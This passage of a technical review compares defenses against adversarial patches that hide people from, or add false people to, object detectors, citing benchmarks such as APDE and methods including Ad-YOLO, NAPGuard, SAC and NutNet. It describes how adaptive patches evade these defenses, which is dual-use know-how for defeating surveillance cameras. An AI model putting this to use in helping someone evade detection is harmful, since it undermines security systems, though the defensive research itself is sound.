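Ad-YOLO is barely better than no defense here, far below the 80.31% in the original tests, but the two figures come from different systems. According to the appendix of *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO from its published description and replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN. On images without patches, their version scores six points less than the undefended detector, whereas the original lost only about one, so theirs may be a weaker detector to begin with. They didn't train any YOLO detector with PBCAT because the method must start from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO.

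They also trained Faster R-CNN on unlabeled square patches without the noise, and it scored only 35.4% against the 2019 patch. Adding the noise raised this to 72.8%, and selecting tiles raised it to 77.6%. The results for training on patches without a label (35.4%) and with one (39.0%) come close to the missing experiment, and they suggest that neither kind of training helps much against an attacker who knows the defense. But the two detectors also learned from different patches and photographs, so the difference of 3.6 points doesn't measure the effect of the label alone.

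Combining adversarial training with a step that finds the patch can work better than either alone. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a wavelet transform to measure how sharply neighboring parts of an image differ at several scales. Their program blurs any region where the differences exceed a threshold, then passes the image to a Faster R-CNN adversarially trained to resist faint noise. It does this three times, using the finest one, two and three scales, and merges the detections with those from the original image.

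Blurring and adversarial training each cover a weakness of the other. Low-contrast patterns can escape the blurring, and they cut person AP to 58.78% when the detector had no adversarial training, but AP stayed at 92.71% when it did. A pattern needs stronger contrasts to fool the adversarially trained detector, and the program can find and blur those. The most effective of three attacks designed against the combination left AP at 88.00%, compared with 55.46% for adversarial training alone.

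Zhang and colleagues cite Ad-YOLO but didn't test it. They tested NAPGuard, a separate network trained to find patches so that a program can paint over them. Against attacks that also targeted NAPGuard, it raised AP from 36.99% to 47.00% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN and from 55.46% to 82.13% for the adversarially trained one. Learning to recognize patches can therefore add a lot to adversarial training, at least when the patches are then painted over. NAPGuard didn't help against AdvTexture, where AP fell from 29.08% to 27.57%, perhaps because a pattern that covers all the clothing is harder to locate as a patch.

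A patch class might complement adversarial training in a similar way if the patterns strong enough to hide a person from a robust detector are also easy to recognize as patches. PBCAT would be well suited to testing this because its training program could label the patches automatically.

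## Should the patch class sit inside the detector or in a separate network?

Ad-YOLO finds people and patches with a single network. The alternative is to leave the detector unchanged and run a second network that looks for patches in the same image. That second network can also be trained on ordinary objects. Zheng and colleagues, for example, ran Ad-YOLO in front of other detectors in their benchmark and used only its "patch" boxes. Choosing a separate network therefore doesn't settle whether to train it on ordinary objects too. The APRICOT study tested the effect of that training.

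### Patches with and without other objects

Braunegg and colleagues kept their 1,011 photographs of printed patches, each showing one patch, for development and testing. They made their training images by pasting patches onto COCO photographs at random sizes, angles and positions, whereas every patch in Ad-YOLO's training images is on a person.

They made three training sets. One contained adversarial patches at full intensity, and another contained adversarial patches with various limits on their intensity. The third was a control with patches of Gaussian noise, which are random, unoptimized pixels. If a detector trained on noise finds adversarial patches as well as one trained on them, it doesn't depend on the attack pattern.

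They trained two detectors on each set, both starting from a network that could already detect COCO's 80 classes. One learned patches together with those classes, and the other learned patches alone. They tested all six detectors on 873 phone photographs that volunteers had taken of 54 printed patches in public places. A patch usually filled about 2% of the photograph. All the patches were appearing patches, computed on detectors other than the one under test.

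| Patches in training | Other classes in training | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | Recall at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full intensity | COCO's 80 | 0.943 | 0.686 | 0.981 |
| Adversarial, mixed intensity | COCO's 80 | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.976 |
| Gaussian noise | COCO's 80 | 0.936 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Adversarial, full intensity | None | 0.739 | 0.540 | 0.885 |
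| Adversarial, mixed intensity | None | 0.615 | 0.447 | 0.805 |
| Gaussian noise | None | 0.478 | 0.329 | 0.742 |

Joint training helped with every kind of patch. Braunegg and colleagues infer that learning ordinary objects reduces false alarms. This is plausible, since undefended detectors often mistake these patches for kites, perhaps because both have bright colors. A detector that learns both classes has to learn the difference. But fewer false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors trained on patches alone also missed more patches. Continuing to train on COCO's classes may have kept the network from losing useful features it had learned earlier.

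With joint training, training on noise worked almost as well as training on real adversarial patches (0.936 against 0.943). Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, color and strength of texture are enough to find a patch. These detectors seem to have learned a class something like "a busy, colorful shape that isn't a known object". The high-scoring false alarms fit this description, since they were mostly colorful objects with a lot of texture. The attack pattern mattered much more when the network learned patches alone, and training on noise then lowered AP by 26 points.

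A defender may therefore not need the attacker's own patches for training. But Braunegg and colleagues warn that an attacker can choose plainer colors and textures. The AP figures also come only from photographs that contain a patch, so they don't measure how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use.

The experiment may also help explain Ad-YOLO's failure against appearing attacks. The joint detector had a "person" class too, yet it found 98% of the appearing patches. It had trained on such patches, scattered over whole scenes, so Ad-YOLO's failure may be due more to its training data than to its "person" class. The comparison somewhat favors the joint detector, though, because "patch" had less competition from the other labels. Printed APRICOT patches rarely passed for their intended object on detectors other than the ones they were designed to fool.

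### How NAPGuard works

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *NAPGuard*, a separate patch detector, by modifying YOLOv5 so that its only class is "patch". They focused mainly on naturalistic patches, which attackers constrain to look like ordinary pictures, for example of a dog. They assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail and the natural appearance in its coarser features. NAPGuard uses this assumption both in training and when the detector runs.

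In training, the program makes a sharpened copy $G(x)$ of each image $x$:

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2x$ compares each pixel with its neighbors, usually by adding up the four adjacent pixels and subtracting four times the pixel itself. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and its neighbors have 100, the Laplacian is 400 − 480 = −80. Sharpening subtracts this from the pixel, which raises its brightness to 200. Sharpening gives a plain wall more fine detail, so a patch in front of it no longer stands out just for being busier than its surroundings. Wu and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches blend into a scene in this way.

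The network learns from both versions of the image:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_d(x)+\alpha L_d(G(x))+\beta\lVert F(x)-F(G(x))\rVert^2$$

$L_d$ is YOLOv5's standard detection loss, and $F$ is the output of its backbone, the layers that extract features before the network predicts boxes. The first two terms train the network to find the patch in the original image and in the sharpened copy. The last term penalizes differences between the two images' features, which pushes the network toward features that sharpening changes little. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 10.

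When the detector runs, NAPGuard first blurs parts of the image:

1. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine detail. The program keeps only the coarse detail, which gives a smoothed copy.
2. It marks every pixel whose value in the smoothed copy is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
3. It blurs the marked areas of the original image, leaves the rest unchanged, and passes the result to the patch detector.

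Blurring is meant to suppress natural features so that the attack pattern stands out. But the rule as written selects the brightest areas of the smoothed copy, which may not contain the most natural detail. The new training raised patch AP from 76.84% to 91.89%, and adding blurring raised it only to 92.24%. A variant that blurs everything except the areas with the strongest fine detail reached 92.76%, so the choice of area seems to matter little.

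The training works, but the theory behind it is less certain. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in naturalistic and other patches and found little difference in the fine detail. Sharpened copies may help simply because they make the training images more varied.

Wu and colleagues also needed new data, because the patches that Ji and colleagues had used for Ad-YOLO weren't public. Their GAP dataset has 9,266 images, made with 25 patches from eight attack methods, and 15 of the patches are naturalistic. A program pasted the patches into photographs of people from the Inria and COCO datasets. According to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024), only seven of the 25 patches appear in the training images, so the test images also measure how well a detector recognizes patches it wasn't trained on.

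### Two comparisons that disagree

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained two ordinary YOLOv5 detectors on GAP without sharpening or blurring, one to detect only patches and the other, following Ad-YOLO, to detect patches along with COCO's 80 classes. On the test images, patch AP was 76.84% for the patch-only detector and 54.88% for the jointly trained one. In the APRICOT experiment, by contrast, joint training had raised AP by at least 20 points.

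A difference in training images is a more likely cause of the joint detector's weaker results than the extra classes, which Wu and colleagues think kept the network from learning the attack patterns accurately. If extra classes were harmful in themselves, the APRICOT detectors should have performed worse too. Braunegg and colleagues started from a network already trained to detect COCO's classes and kept training it on COCO's full training set. GAP reuses 288 Inria images and 1,684 COCO images with different patches, so the joint detector had fewer than 2,000 distinct scenes from which to learn 80 classes. All of those scenes contain people, and many of the other classes must be rare in them.

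The position of the patches may also matter. In GAP, the patches are on people, so the joint detector has to report two objects in the same place, while most APRICOT patches are on their own.

The extra classes did little harm on attacks seen in training. With T-SEA, the attack method that supplied five of the seven training patches, the joint detector reached 94.79% and the separate network 99.42%. Most of the gap came from attacks missing from the training images. This would make sense if the joint detector had too few examples of either patches or ordinary objects to generalize.

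The two results are compatible if learning ordinary objects improves patch detection only when the network has enough examples of those objects. Training both kinds of YOLOv5 on GAP's patches pasted into the full COCO training set could test this. Neither result is a reason to put the patch class inside the detector that needs protection, because a separate network could also learn COCO's classes to detect patches better, and the program could then discard every box except the patches.

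### From boxes to pixels

NAPGuard returns boxes, but painting over a patch requires knowing which pixels it covers. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to mark those pixels. Their method, SAC, fills in any parts of the patch's shape that the network missed, paints the whole shape black, and runs the unchanged detector on the altered image. They remove the patch because a detector uses the context around each object, so a patch can disturb detections far beyond its edges.

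The network that finds the patch is a U-Net, a common design for labeling images pixel by pixel. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and the program treats pixels above 0.5 as part of the patch. Liu and colleagues first trained the U-Net on images with patches computed against Faster R-CNN, mixed with some unpatched images. It learned what these patches look like, but an attacker could still compute one that it would miss.

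They then attacked the U-Net itself during training, which they call self-adversarial training. For each image $x$, the program chooses a location $l$ and looks for the patch that causes the largest error there:

$$\hat P=\arg\max_P\,L\big(S(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big)$$

$S$ is the U-Net, $A$ pastes the patch $P$ onto the image, and $M$ is the correct mask, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The loss $L$ grows as the U-Net's probabilities move away from the correct mask. The program takes 200 steps to find each patch and then adjusts the U-Net to reduce

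$$\lambda L(S(x),0)+(1-\lambda)L\big(S(A(x,l,\hat P)),\,M\big)$$

The first term trains the U-Net to mark nothing in an unpatched image, and the second trains it to find the patch that has just fooled it. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the patched images have more weight than the unpatched ones. Because the patches change as the U-Net improves, Gittings and colleagues' objection to training on fixed patches does not apply.

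This stage doesn't involve an object detector. The program sets the patch's location, which gives the correct mask without any labels for people or cars. A patch that fools the U-Net may be harmless to a detector. Liu and colleagues say the training makes the U-Net better at finding any "patch-like" area. The noise control in the APRICOT experiment also suggests that a network can learn to find patches from examples that don't attack any detector.

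### Completing the shape

Under attack, the U-Net may mark only part of a patch, and the rest could still hide a person. SAC therefore assumes that the patch is a square and looks for squares that roughly fit what the U-Net marked. At every position in the image, it takes a square of side $s$, counts the pixels where the square and the U-Net's mask disagree, and divides by the square's area, $s^2$. If the result is at most a threshold $\gamma$, SAC adds the whole square to the final mask.

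Suppose a patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the U-Net marks 7,000 of its 10,000 pixels plus 500 pixels outside it by mistake. The mask and the true square then differ on 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 pixels, or 0.35 of the patch's area. SAC starts with a threshold of 0.1, which is too strict for this square, and raises it to 0.37 if no square qualifies. At 0.37 the true square qualifies, so the final mask covers the whole patch. Squares shifted by a few pixels may also qualify, which would extend the mask slightly beyond the patch.

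This guarantees that no part of the patch remains visible if the U-Net's error is within the threshold. But an attacker can escape the guarantee by pushing the error above the threshold. The guarantee also requires the patch to have one of the shapes and sizes that the program tries, which on COCO were squares with sides from 25 to 125 pixels. For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues combine the completed squares with everything the U-Net marked.

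Self-adversarial training contributed far more than shape completion. Against attacks on the whole system with 100 by 100 pixel patches, self-adversarial training raised mAP from 18.7% to 40.5%, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%.

A mask can follow the outline of a patch more closely than a box can. When the patch is circular, the corners outside it make up 21% of the box's area, so painting over the box hides some of the surrounding scene. Zheng and colleagues attribute NAPGuard's weaker results on irregular shapes to rectangular boxes and to training only on rectangular patches. But the drop was less than five points, and each shape came from a different attack, so shape may not be the cause. Masks also take more work to label in real photographs, and Liu and colleagues needed three annotators to outline the patches in APRICOT.

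### Finding suspicious regions without a patch class

A program can also use the detector's own calculations to find the patch. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a chosen output, on YOLO's "person" probability. They were surprised to find that a patch computed to hide a person often contributes more to that probability than anything else in the image. The 2019 attack lowers objectness, and for about half of the patch's pixels, the change that lowers objectness also raises the Grad-CAM score, compared with only 8% of ordinary pixels.

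Their filter paints the 15% of pixels with the highest scores gray before YOLO runs on the image. YOLO missed the person in all 50 patched test images without the filter, but in only four with it. It still found the person in all 50 unpatched images when the filter was on. The filter needs no examples of patches and no retraining. But it paints over 15% of every image, whether or not there is a patch, so a guard can't use it to find out that somebody is carrying one.

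The filter also relies on existing patches having high Grad-CAM scores, which an attacker can lower. When Liang and colleagues adjusted the 50 patches to lower their scores, 28 got past the filter.

A slower proposed check doesn't depend on how the patch looks. It starts with a small region where the "person" probability is high and enlarges it step by step, running YOLO each time. If YOLO finds a person in part of an image, it should still find them when given more of the image. A person who disappears as the region grows probably has a patch. The check caught 95 of 100 patched images, including 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, and raised no false alarms on 100 unpatched images. Unlike the filter, it reports an attack.

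*PAD* (2024) also avoids training on patches. It looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and respond differently when the image is recompressed, and removes them. Such a general rule could cover attacks that no training set includes. A patch class is much faster because the network has already learned to recognize patches.

### Speed, retraining and exposure to attack

The designs differ widely in how much time they add to each image:

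| Design | What finds the patch | Output | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO as its own detector | The detector itself | "Patch" boxes | Almost none |
| SAC | A separate network | A mask | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO in front of another detector | A separate network | "Patch" boxes | 62 ms |
| Grad-CAM filter | The detector's gradients | A partly gray image | 85 ms |
| NAPGuard | A separate network | "Patch" boxes | 459 ms |
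| Region growing | Repeated runs of the detector | An alarm | 1,520 ms |
| *PAD* | A general segmentation network | A mask | 32,100 ms |

Liang and colleagues timed their own two methods, and Zheng and colleagues timed the other separate systems, so small differences between the two sets of timings mean little. Ji and colleagues call Ad-YOLO's delay negligible, which is consistent with the tiny size of its extra output.

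A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each frame. At the benchmark's speed, even SAC alone would take slightly longer than that, and the detector has to wait for the masked image. A separate network that only raises an alarm could run alongside the detector or check one frame in ten, since a person carrying a patch usually stays in view for more than a moment.

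The shared design saves this time but requires retraining the whole detector. The operator then has to check that it still detects everything it did before, and may have to repeat the process when new kinds of patch appear. Someone who bought a camera with a closed detector cannot retrain it at all. A separate network does not change the detector's weights and can serve several detectors at once. Liu and colleagues put SAC in front of SSD without retraining the U-Net, and against one attack with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, SSD's mAP rose from 10.4% to 38.5%. Adding a class is simpler for an operator who trains the detector anyway, but a separate network is the practical choice for anyone else.

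Zheng and colleagues relay the concern that attackers can also target a separate defense network. But a shared network isn't clearly safer, because an adaptive attacker has to lower both the "person" and "patch" scores in either design. In a shared detector, both scores depend on the same features, so disrupting those features might lower both at once. Separate networks could be harder to fool because one pattern would have to disrupt both sets of features.

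Masking can also hide real people when the patch finder makes a mistake. When Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches, *PAD* tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, which led the detector to make wrong predictions. If Ad-YOLO wrongly labels a printed shirt as a patch, it raises a false alarm, but the image stays intact and the detector can still report the person wearing the shirt.

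## Does reporting a patch undo the attack?

A system that reports the patch may still miss the person holding it in a hiding attack, or list a person who isn't there in an appearing attack. A test of a patch class therefore needs to measure whether the system reports the patch, whether it detects the hidden person again, and whether it stops reporting the false object.

Ad-YOLO detects patches and people in a single pass. Ji and colleagues tested it on Inria test photographs with the 40 patches they had kept out of training, and measured an AP of 83.91% for patches and 77.82% for people. Training with the patch label may improve the network, but once the detector is running, a "patch" box doesn't affect the other boxes unless the operator adds a rule for using it. Ad-YOLO can therefore miss a patch in a crowd and still find everyone.

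### What a system can do with the report

After finding a patch, a system can raise an alarm, paint over the patch and run the detector again (masking), or delete boxes that overlap the patch. Suppose a warehouse camera looks for people, and its patch finder outlines every patch exactly. The deletion rule removes any "person" box whose IoU with a patch box is above 0.5.

| Scene | Alarm | Masking | Deletion |
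|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder measuring 90 × 250 pixels holds a 60 × 60 hiding patch | A guard looks and sees the intruder | 84% of the intruder's box stays visible, so the detector probably finds them | There is no "person" box to delete, and the intruder stays hidden |
| A 60 × 60 appearing patch hangs in an empty aisle, inside a false "person" box of 64 × 66 | A guard looks and sees nobody | The false person disappears | The IoU is 0.85, so the false person disappears |
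| An intruder crouches behind a crate with 90 × 110 pixels showing, and holds a 90 × 90 patch | A guard looks and sees the intruder | Paint covers 82% of what was visible and probably hides them | The IoU is 0.82, so if the detector does find the intruder, the rule deletes a correct box |

How well the deletion rule works depends on its IoU threshold. In the first scene, the patch and the intruder's box have an IoU of 0.16. A rule that deleted every box touching a patch would remove the intruder whenever the detector found them, completing the attack. A threshold of 0.5 usually separates false people from real ones because a false person's box fits the patch closely, while a real person's box is much larger. This threshold fails when the pattern covers most of the visible person, as a printed garment would.

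The alarm works in all three scenes, but only because a guard is available. A self-driving car needs the pedestrian's position immediately. An attacker could also tape patches all over the site until the guards stop responding. For many security cameras, though, an alarm may be enough, since it draws attention to anyone carrying a patch to avoid being noticed. Liu and colleagues describe DetectorGuard, an earlier defense, as an alerting algorithm that doesn't locate or remove the patch. They note that SAC's masks could trigger alerts too.

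Of the three rules, only masking can both recover a hidden person and remove a false one without human help. Most of the defenses researchers have compared use it.

### The APDE benchmark

The largest comparison is the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who built the APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) dataset. They ran eight attacks on each of 11 detectors to make 88 patches, and made six more with five other attacks, each run on one or two detectors. They pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 images from Inria and COCO, which produced 94,000 patched images. They put hiding patches on every labeled person and appearing patches, 30 to 80 pixels wide, at random places in photographs without people.

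The 13 attacks are less varied than they appear, because three of them are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch. Those three account for 33 of the 94 patches. NAPGuard was trained on some T-SEA patches, so the averages may favor it somewhat.

The main comparison covers nine defenses. Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and SAC learned from examples of patches, and the other six look for other signs of one:

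- *PAD* looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings.
- LGS looks for places where neighboring pixels differ sharply.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and uses a small network to complete their outline.
- Zmask looks for unusually strong activity in a network's internal features.
- DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to locate the patch and repaint the area.
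- NutNet looks for areas that a network trained on ordinary images can't reproduce.

With hiding patches computed against each detector, person AP was:

| Defense | Mean over the 11 detectors (%) | Lowest result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
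| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| *PAD* | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |

Without patches, the same detectors average 92.70%. Ad-YOLO therefore recovers about half of the drop that the patches caused, and the three best defenses recover about three quarters.

The differences among those three are too small to matter. NutNet did better than NAPGuard on six detectors and worse on five. On YOLOv7, which the patches harm least, NutNet lowered AP from 65.14% to 63.66%, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.74%. NutNet's worst case, however, is nine points better than NAPGuard's. A network trained to recognize patches can thus do about as well on average as the best methods that don't train on patches, at least when the attacker ignores the defense.

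For the Ad-YOLO row, Zheng and colleagues used only Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes, as masks for other detectors. The 63.12% therefore measures how useful those boxes are to other detectors, not how well the detector that Ji and colleagues designed performs. Even the YOLOv2 figure, 57.01%, comes from running an ordinary YOLOv2 on masked images. The original Ad-YOLO needs no mask, and APDE doesn't show where it would rank. It scored 80.31% in its own white-box test, which used different images and a single attack method.

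### How NutNet works

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NutNet, an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to redraw it. NutNet cuts a 416 by 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and redraws each block separately. Small blocks help because a patch that fills 2% of the image can fill a whole block.

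An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images tends to learn to copy whatever it receives, patches included. Lin and colleagues prevent this by pasting stretched and scaled pieces of random noise into some training images and teaching the network to redraw these images badly. In effect, training minimizes

$$D(x,E(x))+D\big(\mu(E(x_t)),0\big)+D\big(\sigma^2(E(x_t)),1\big)$$

Here $E$ is the autoencoder, $D$ measures the difference between its two arguments, $x$ is an ordinary image and $x_t$ is the same image with noise pasted in. The first term trains the autoencoder to copy the ordinary image faithfully. The other two push its output for the altered image toward noise with mean $\mu = 0$ and variance $\sigma^2 = 1$.

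At run time, the system marks every block with a large average error and every pixel with a large error, then paints over only the marked pixels inside marked blocks. With both conditions, YOLOv3 reached a person AP of 83.7% against the 2019 patch. Using only the blocks gave 76.3%, because whole squares of the scene disappeared, and using only the pixels gave 68.7%, because specks of paint covered the image.

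A detector with a patch class learns what patches look like. NutNet instead learns the appearance of everything else, but it also learns to reject pasted noise, so the two approaches partly overlap. Noise patches worked almost as well as real ones for training the joint APRICOT detector, so noise may have some of the same effects in both systems.

Newer defenses also try not to depend on known patches. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model trained on clean images to regenerate the image content, and *AntiStyler* masks pixels that have the "random" style its designers associate with attacks.

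### Why better location doesn't guarantee better defense

Researchers often judge a patch finder by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues found this to be a poor guide to whether the defense works. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the fewest successful attacks. For the 2019 attack, they report the overlap between the masks and the real patches alongside person AP, which was 33.89% without a defense:

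| Defense | Overlap with the patch (%) | Person AP after masking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 65.18 | 74.36 |
| *PAD* | 21.35 | 68.36 |
| SAC | 20.92 | 52.37 |
| NutNet | 20.80 | 72.32 |
| Ad-YOLO | 17.85 | 57.34 |
| DIFFender | 8.34 | 51.59 |

Location matters somewhat, since the method that locates patches most accurately also has the highest AP here and the least accurate has the lowest. But SAC, PAD and NutNet have almost the same overlap, and their AP differs by up to 20 points.

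The overlap score explains much of this. It is the IoU of the masks and the patches, added up over all images:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n(TP_n+FP_n+FN_n)}$$

For image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels that the mask covers, $FN_n$ the number it misses, and $FP_n$ the number of other pixels it covers by mistake. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers 2,000 of them and nothing else scores 0.2, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch plus 40,000 pixels of wall. The first mask leaves most of the attack in place, while the second removes all of it and hides little that matters. If those 40,000 pixels showed people instead of wall, the score would still be 0.2, but the mask would hide the people the system is supposed to find.

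SAC and *PAD* fit this pattern. Zheng and colleagues observed that SAC tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch, while *PAD* tends to also cover a lot of background. Masking too much is often less harmful than masking too little, unless the mask covers a person, as *PAD*'s did in the tests with printed patches.

A mask also doesn't have to cover the whole patch to stop the attack. When Lin and colleagues covered a randomly chosen half of the 2019 patch, YOLOv2's person AP rose from 21.8% to 72.2%. Covering 90% raised it only to 78.3%. A hiding patch seems to need most of its pattern to work. Missing a whole corner may be worse than missing scattered pixels, because it leaves a piece of the pattern intact. This matters for detectors that return boxes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard often drew boxes too small for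 the patch, or none at all, on four datasets other than Inria. Its patch AP was between 43% and 58% on those datasets, compared with 99% on Inria.

### What masking can't restore

Zheng and colleagues also found that the defenses locate large patches more accurately than small ones but recover fewer of the people behind them. Lin and colleagues ran an experiment that explains this. They enlarged the 2019 patch step by step and compared it with a plain gray square of the same size. YOLOv2's person AP, which was 84.7% without any patch, fell as follows:

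| Patch height, as a share of the diagonal of the person's box | Adversarial patch (%) | Adversarial patch with NutNet (%) | Plain gray square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

NutNet brings AP to within four points of its value with the gray square at every size, so it removes nearly all of the pattern's effect. The remaining effect comes from covering the body. If a person's box measures 90 by 250 pixels, the largest patch is wider than the person and covers about 43% of the box. An attacker willing to carry a board that large could hide from this detector without printing anything on it.

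The same limit applies to Ad-YOLO's original design, which has to recognize the person from whatever the patch leaves visible. With a patch class, however, the detector can still report a large patch and trigger an alarm even if it doesn't find the person.

Filling the masked area with plausible content helps a little. When Lin and colleagues had a second network repaint it, AP against the 2019 patch rose from 75.9% to 80.3%, but speed fell from 41 to 17.7 frames per second. Zheng and colleagues compared black paint, gray paint and repainting across all nine defenses. Black did slightly better than gray, repainting had mixed results, and the choice of fill mattered much less than how well the defense found the patch.

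Masking also works on printed patches. Lin and colleagues filmed each patch for more than 40 seconds while the camera and the object moved relative to each other. NutNet reduced the share of frames in which the attack succeeded from 83.0% to 0.7% for the 2019 hiding patch, and from 98.7% to 5.6% for a patch that YOLOv2 reported as a person.

### Removing people who aren't there

For appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues used one patch, computed to make YOLOv2 report a person, and tested it on six detectors. A lower person AP now means a better defense:

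| Detector | No defense (%) | SAC (%) | Ad-YOLO (%) | NAPGuard (%) | NutNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 35.43 | 18.23 | 35.13 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 23.36 | 24.07 | 25.84 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.93 | 10.96 | 14.48 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.59 | 6.20 | 13.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 2.99 | 7.01 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

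NAPGuard and NutNet removed nearly all the false people, unlike Ad-YOLO, whose failure Zheng and colleagues blame on its "person" class.

Their explanation has some support. They computed the patch on YOLOv2, and Ad-YOLO is YOLOv2 with one more class, so both may well classify the same pattern as a person. NAPGuard has no "person" class and is built on YOLOv5. It also had no appearing patches in its training data, since all eight attack methods in Wu and colleagues' dataset hide people, yet it still succeeded.

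But a defense can fail even without a "person" class. SAC only separates patch pixels from other pixels. Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO made matters worse, but in their own results SAC did too, on YOLOv3 and SSD. When Lin and colleagues tested another appearing patch in street scenes, SAC barely lowered YOLOv2's AP for false people, from 97.2% to 96.8%.

SAC's failures probably come from its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained SAC's U-Net on APRICOT's printed appearing patches, SAC reduced the share of these patches that made the detector report the intended object from 7.97% to 2.17%. Ad-YOLO, which was trained only on hiding patches, may have failed for the same reason.

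Patches that hide people and patches that create false ones also need different amounts of masking. Lin and colleagues varied the error threshold above which NutNet masks a pixel. At the lowest threshold, AP for false people on YOLOv2 was zero, but person AP under the hiding attack was only 64.8%. At the highest threshold, person AP under the hiding attack rose to 79.4%, but AP for false people rose to 45.7%. Extra masking does no harm when nobody is in the scene, but it can cover part of a real person. A patch finder tuned only to recover hidden people may therefore mask too little of a patch that creates false ones.

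AP after masking can't show whether Ad-YOLO mislabeled the appearing patches or overlooked them, because the other detector receives an unmasked patch in both cases. Zheng and colleagues could find out by counting the labels Ad-YOLO gave those patches. The difference matters in the original design, where Ad-YOLO is the only detector. It would report a false person if it labeled the patch "person", but it would correctly report an empty scene if it returned no box there, even though its masks fail to protect other detectors.

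## Does the patch class recognize patches unlike those it was trained on?

Attackers compute their own patches, so a defender can't collect them all in advance. The "patch" class is therefore much more useful if it has learned something that adversarial patches have in common than if it has only learned what its training patches look like. Ad-YOLO's training patches all came from one attack on versions of one detector.

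### Ad-YOLO's held-out patches

Ji and colleagues measured how well Ad-YOLO finds people in every combination of familiar and new photographs and patches:

| Photographs | Patches | Person AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From training | From training | 79.70 |
| New | From training | 78.70 |
| From training | New | 78.63 |
| New | New | 77.82 |

Performance drops about one point on new patches, no more than it does on new photographs. But the 40 new patches may closely resemble the training patches, because the whole collection consists of snapshots from only 20 optimization runs. If Ji and colleagues drew the 40 at random, the training set contains, on average, seven snapshots from other stages of the same run for each new patch. Holding out four complete runs, which would also make 40 patches, would have been a harder test, though the patches would still come from the same attack on the same four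 models.

These figures also measure how well Ad-YOLO finds people, which it can do without recognizing the patch. The only figure for the "patch" label is the AP of 83.91% on new patches in new photographs. Without a matching figure for the training patches, we can't tell whether recognition got worse on new ones. The white-box test used new patches that look quite different from those computed against YOLOv2, but Ji and colleagues reported only person AP for that test.

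Ji and colleagues also printed some of the 40 patches, fixed them to people's chests, and photographed them in two settings. In the four pairs of pictures they show, the original YOLOv2 misses the wearer, while Ad-YOLO detects both the person and the patch. Ad-YOLO can therefore recognize printed patches, but Ji and colleagues don't report how often it does.

### Patches that look like dogs

Zheng and colleagues provide a much harder test, because their APDE benchmark includes attacks that Ad-YOLO never trained on. Two of them make naturalistic patches. Instead of changing pixels directly, the attacker uses an image generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture, and searches for the numbers whose picture best hides a person:

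$$z^*=\arg\min_z L(G(z))$$

Here $L$ is the detector's score for people who carry the picture. If the generator draws only dogs, the patch always looks like a dog. GNAP's generator is a generative adversarial network, and DM-NAP's is the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.

When Zheng and colleagues masked the areas that Ad-YOLO labeled "patch", the results depended heavily on the kind of patch:

| Attack | Person AP, no defense (%) | Person AP with Ad-YOLO's masks (%) | Gain (points) | Overlap of masks and patches (%) |
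|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 33.89 | 57.34 | 23.45 | 17.85 |
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 56.30 | 19.73 | 22.39 |
| TC-EGA, a clothing texture | 44.41 | 64.32 | 19.91 | 35.90 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 75.48 | 2.00 | 4.61 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 72.16 | 0.93 | 1.84 |

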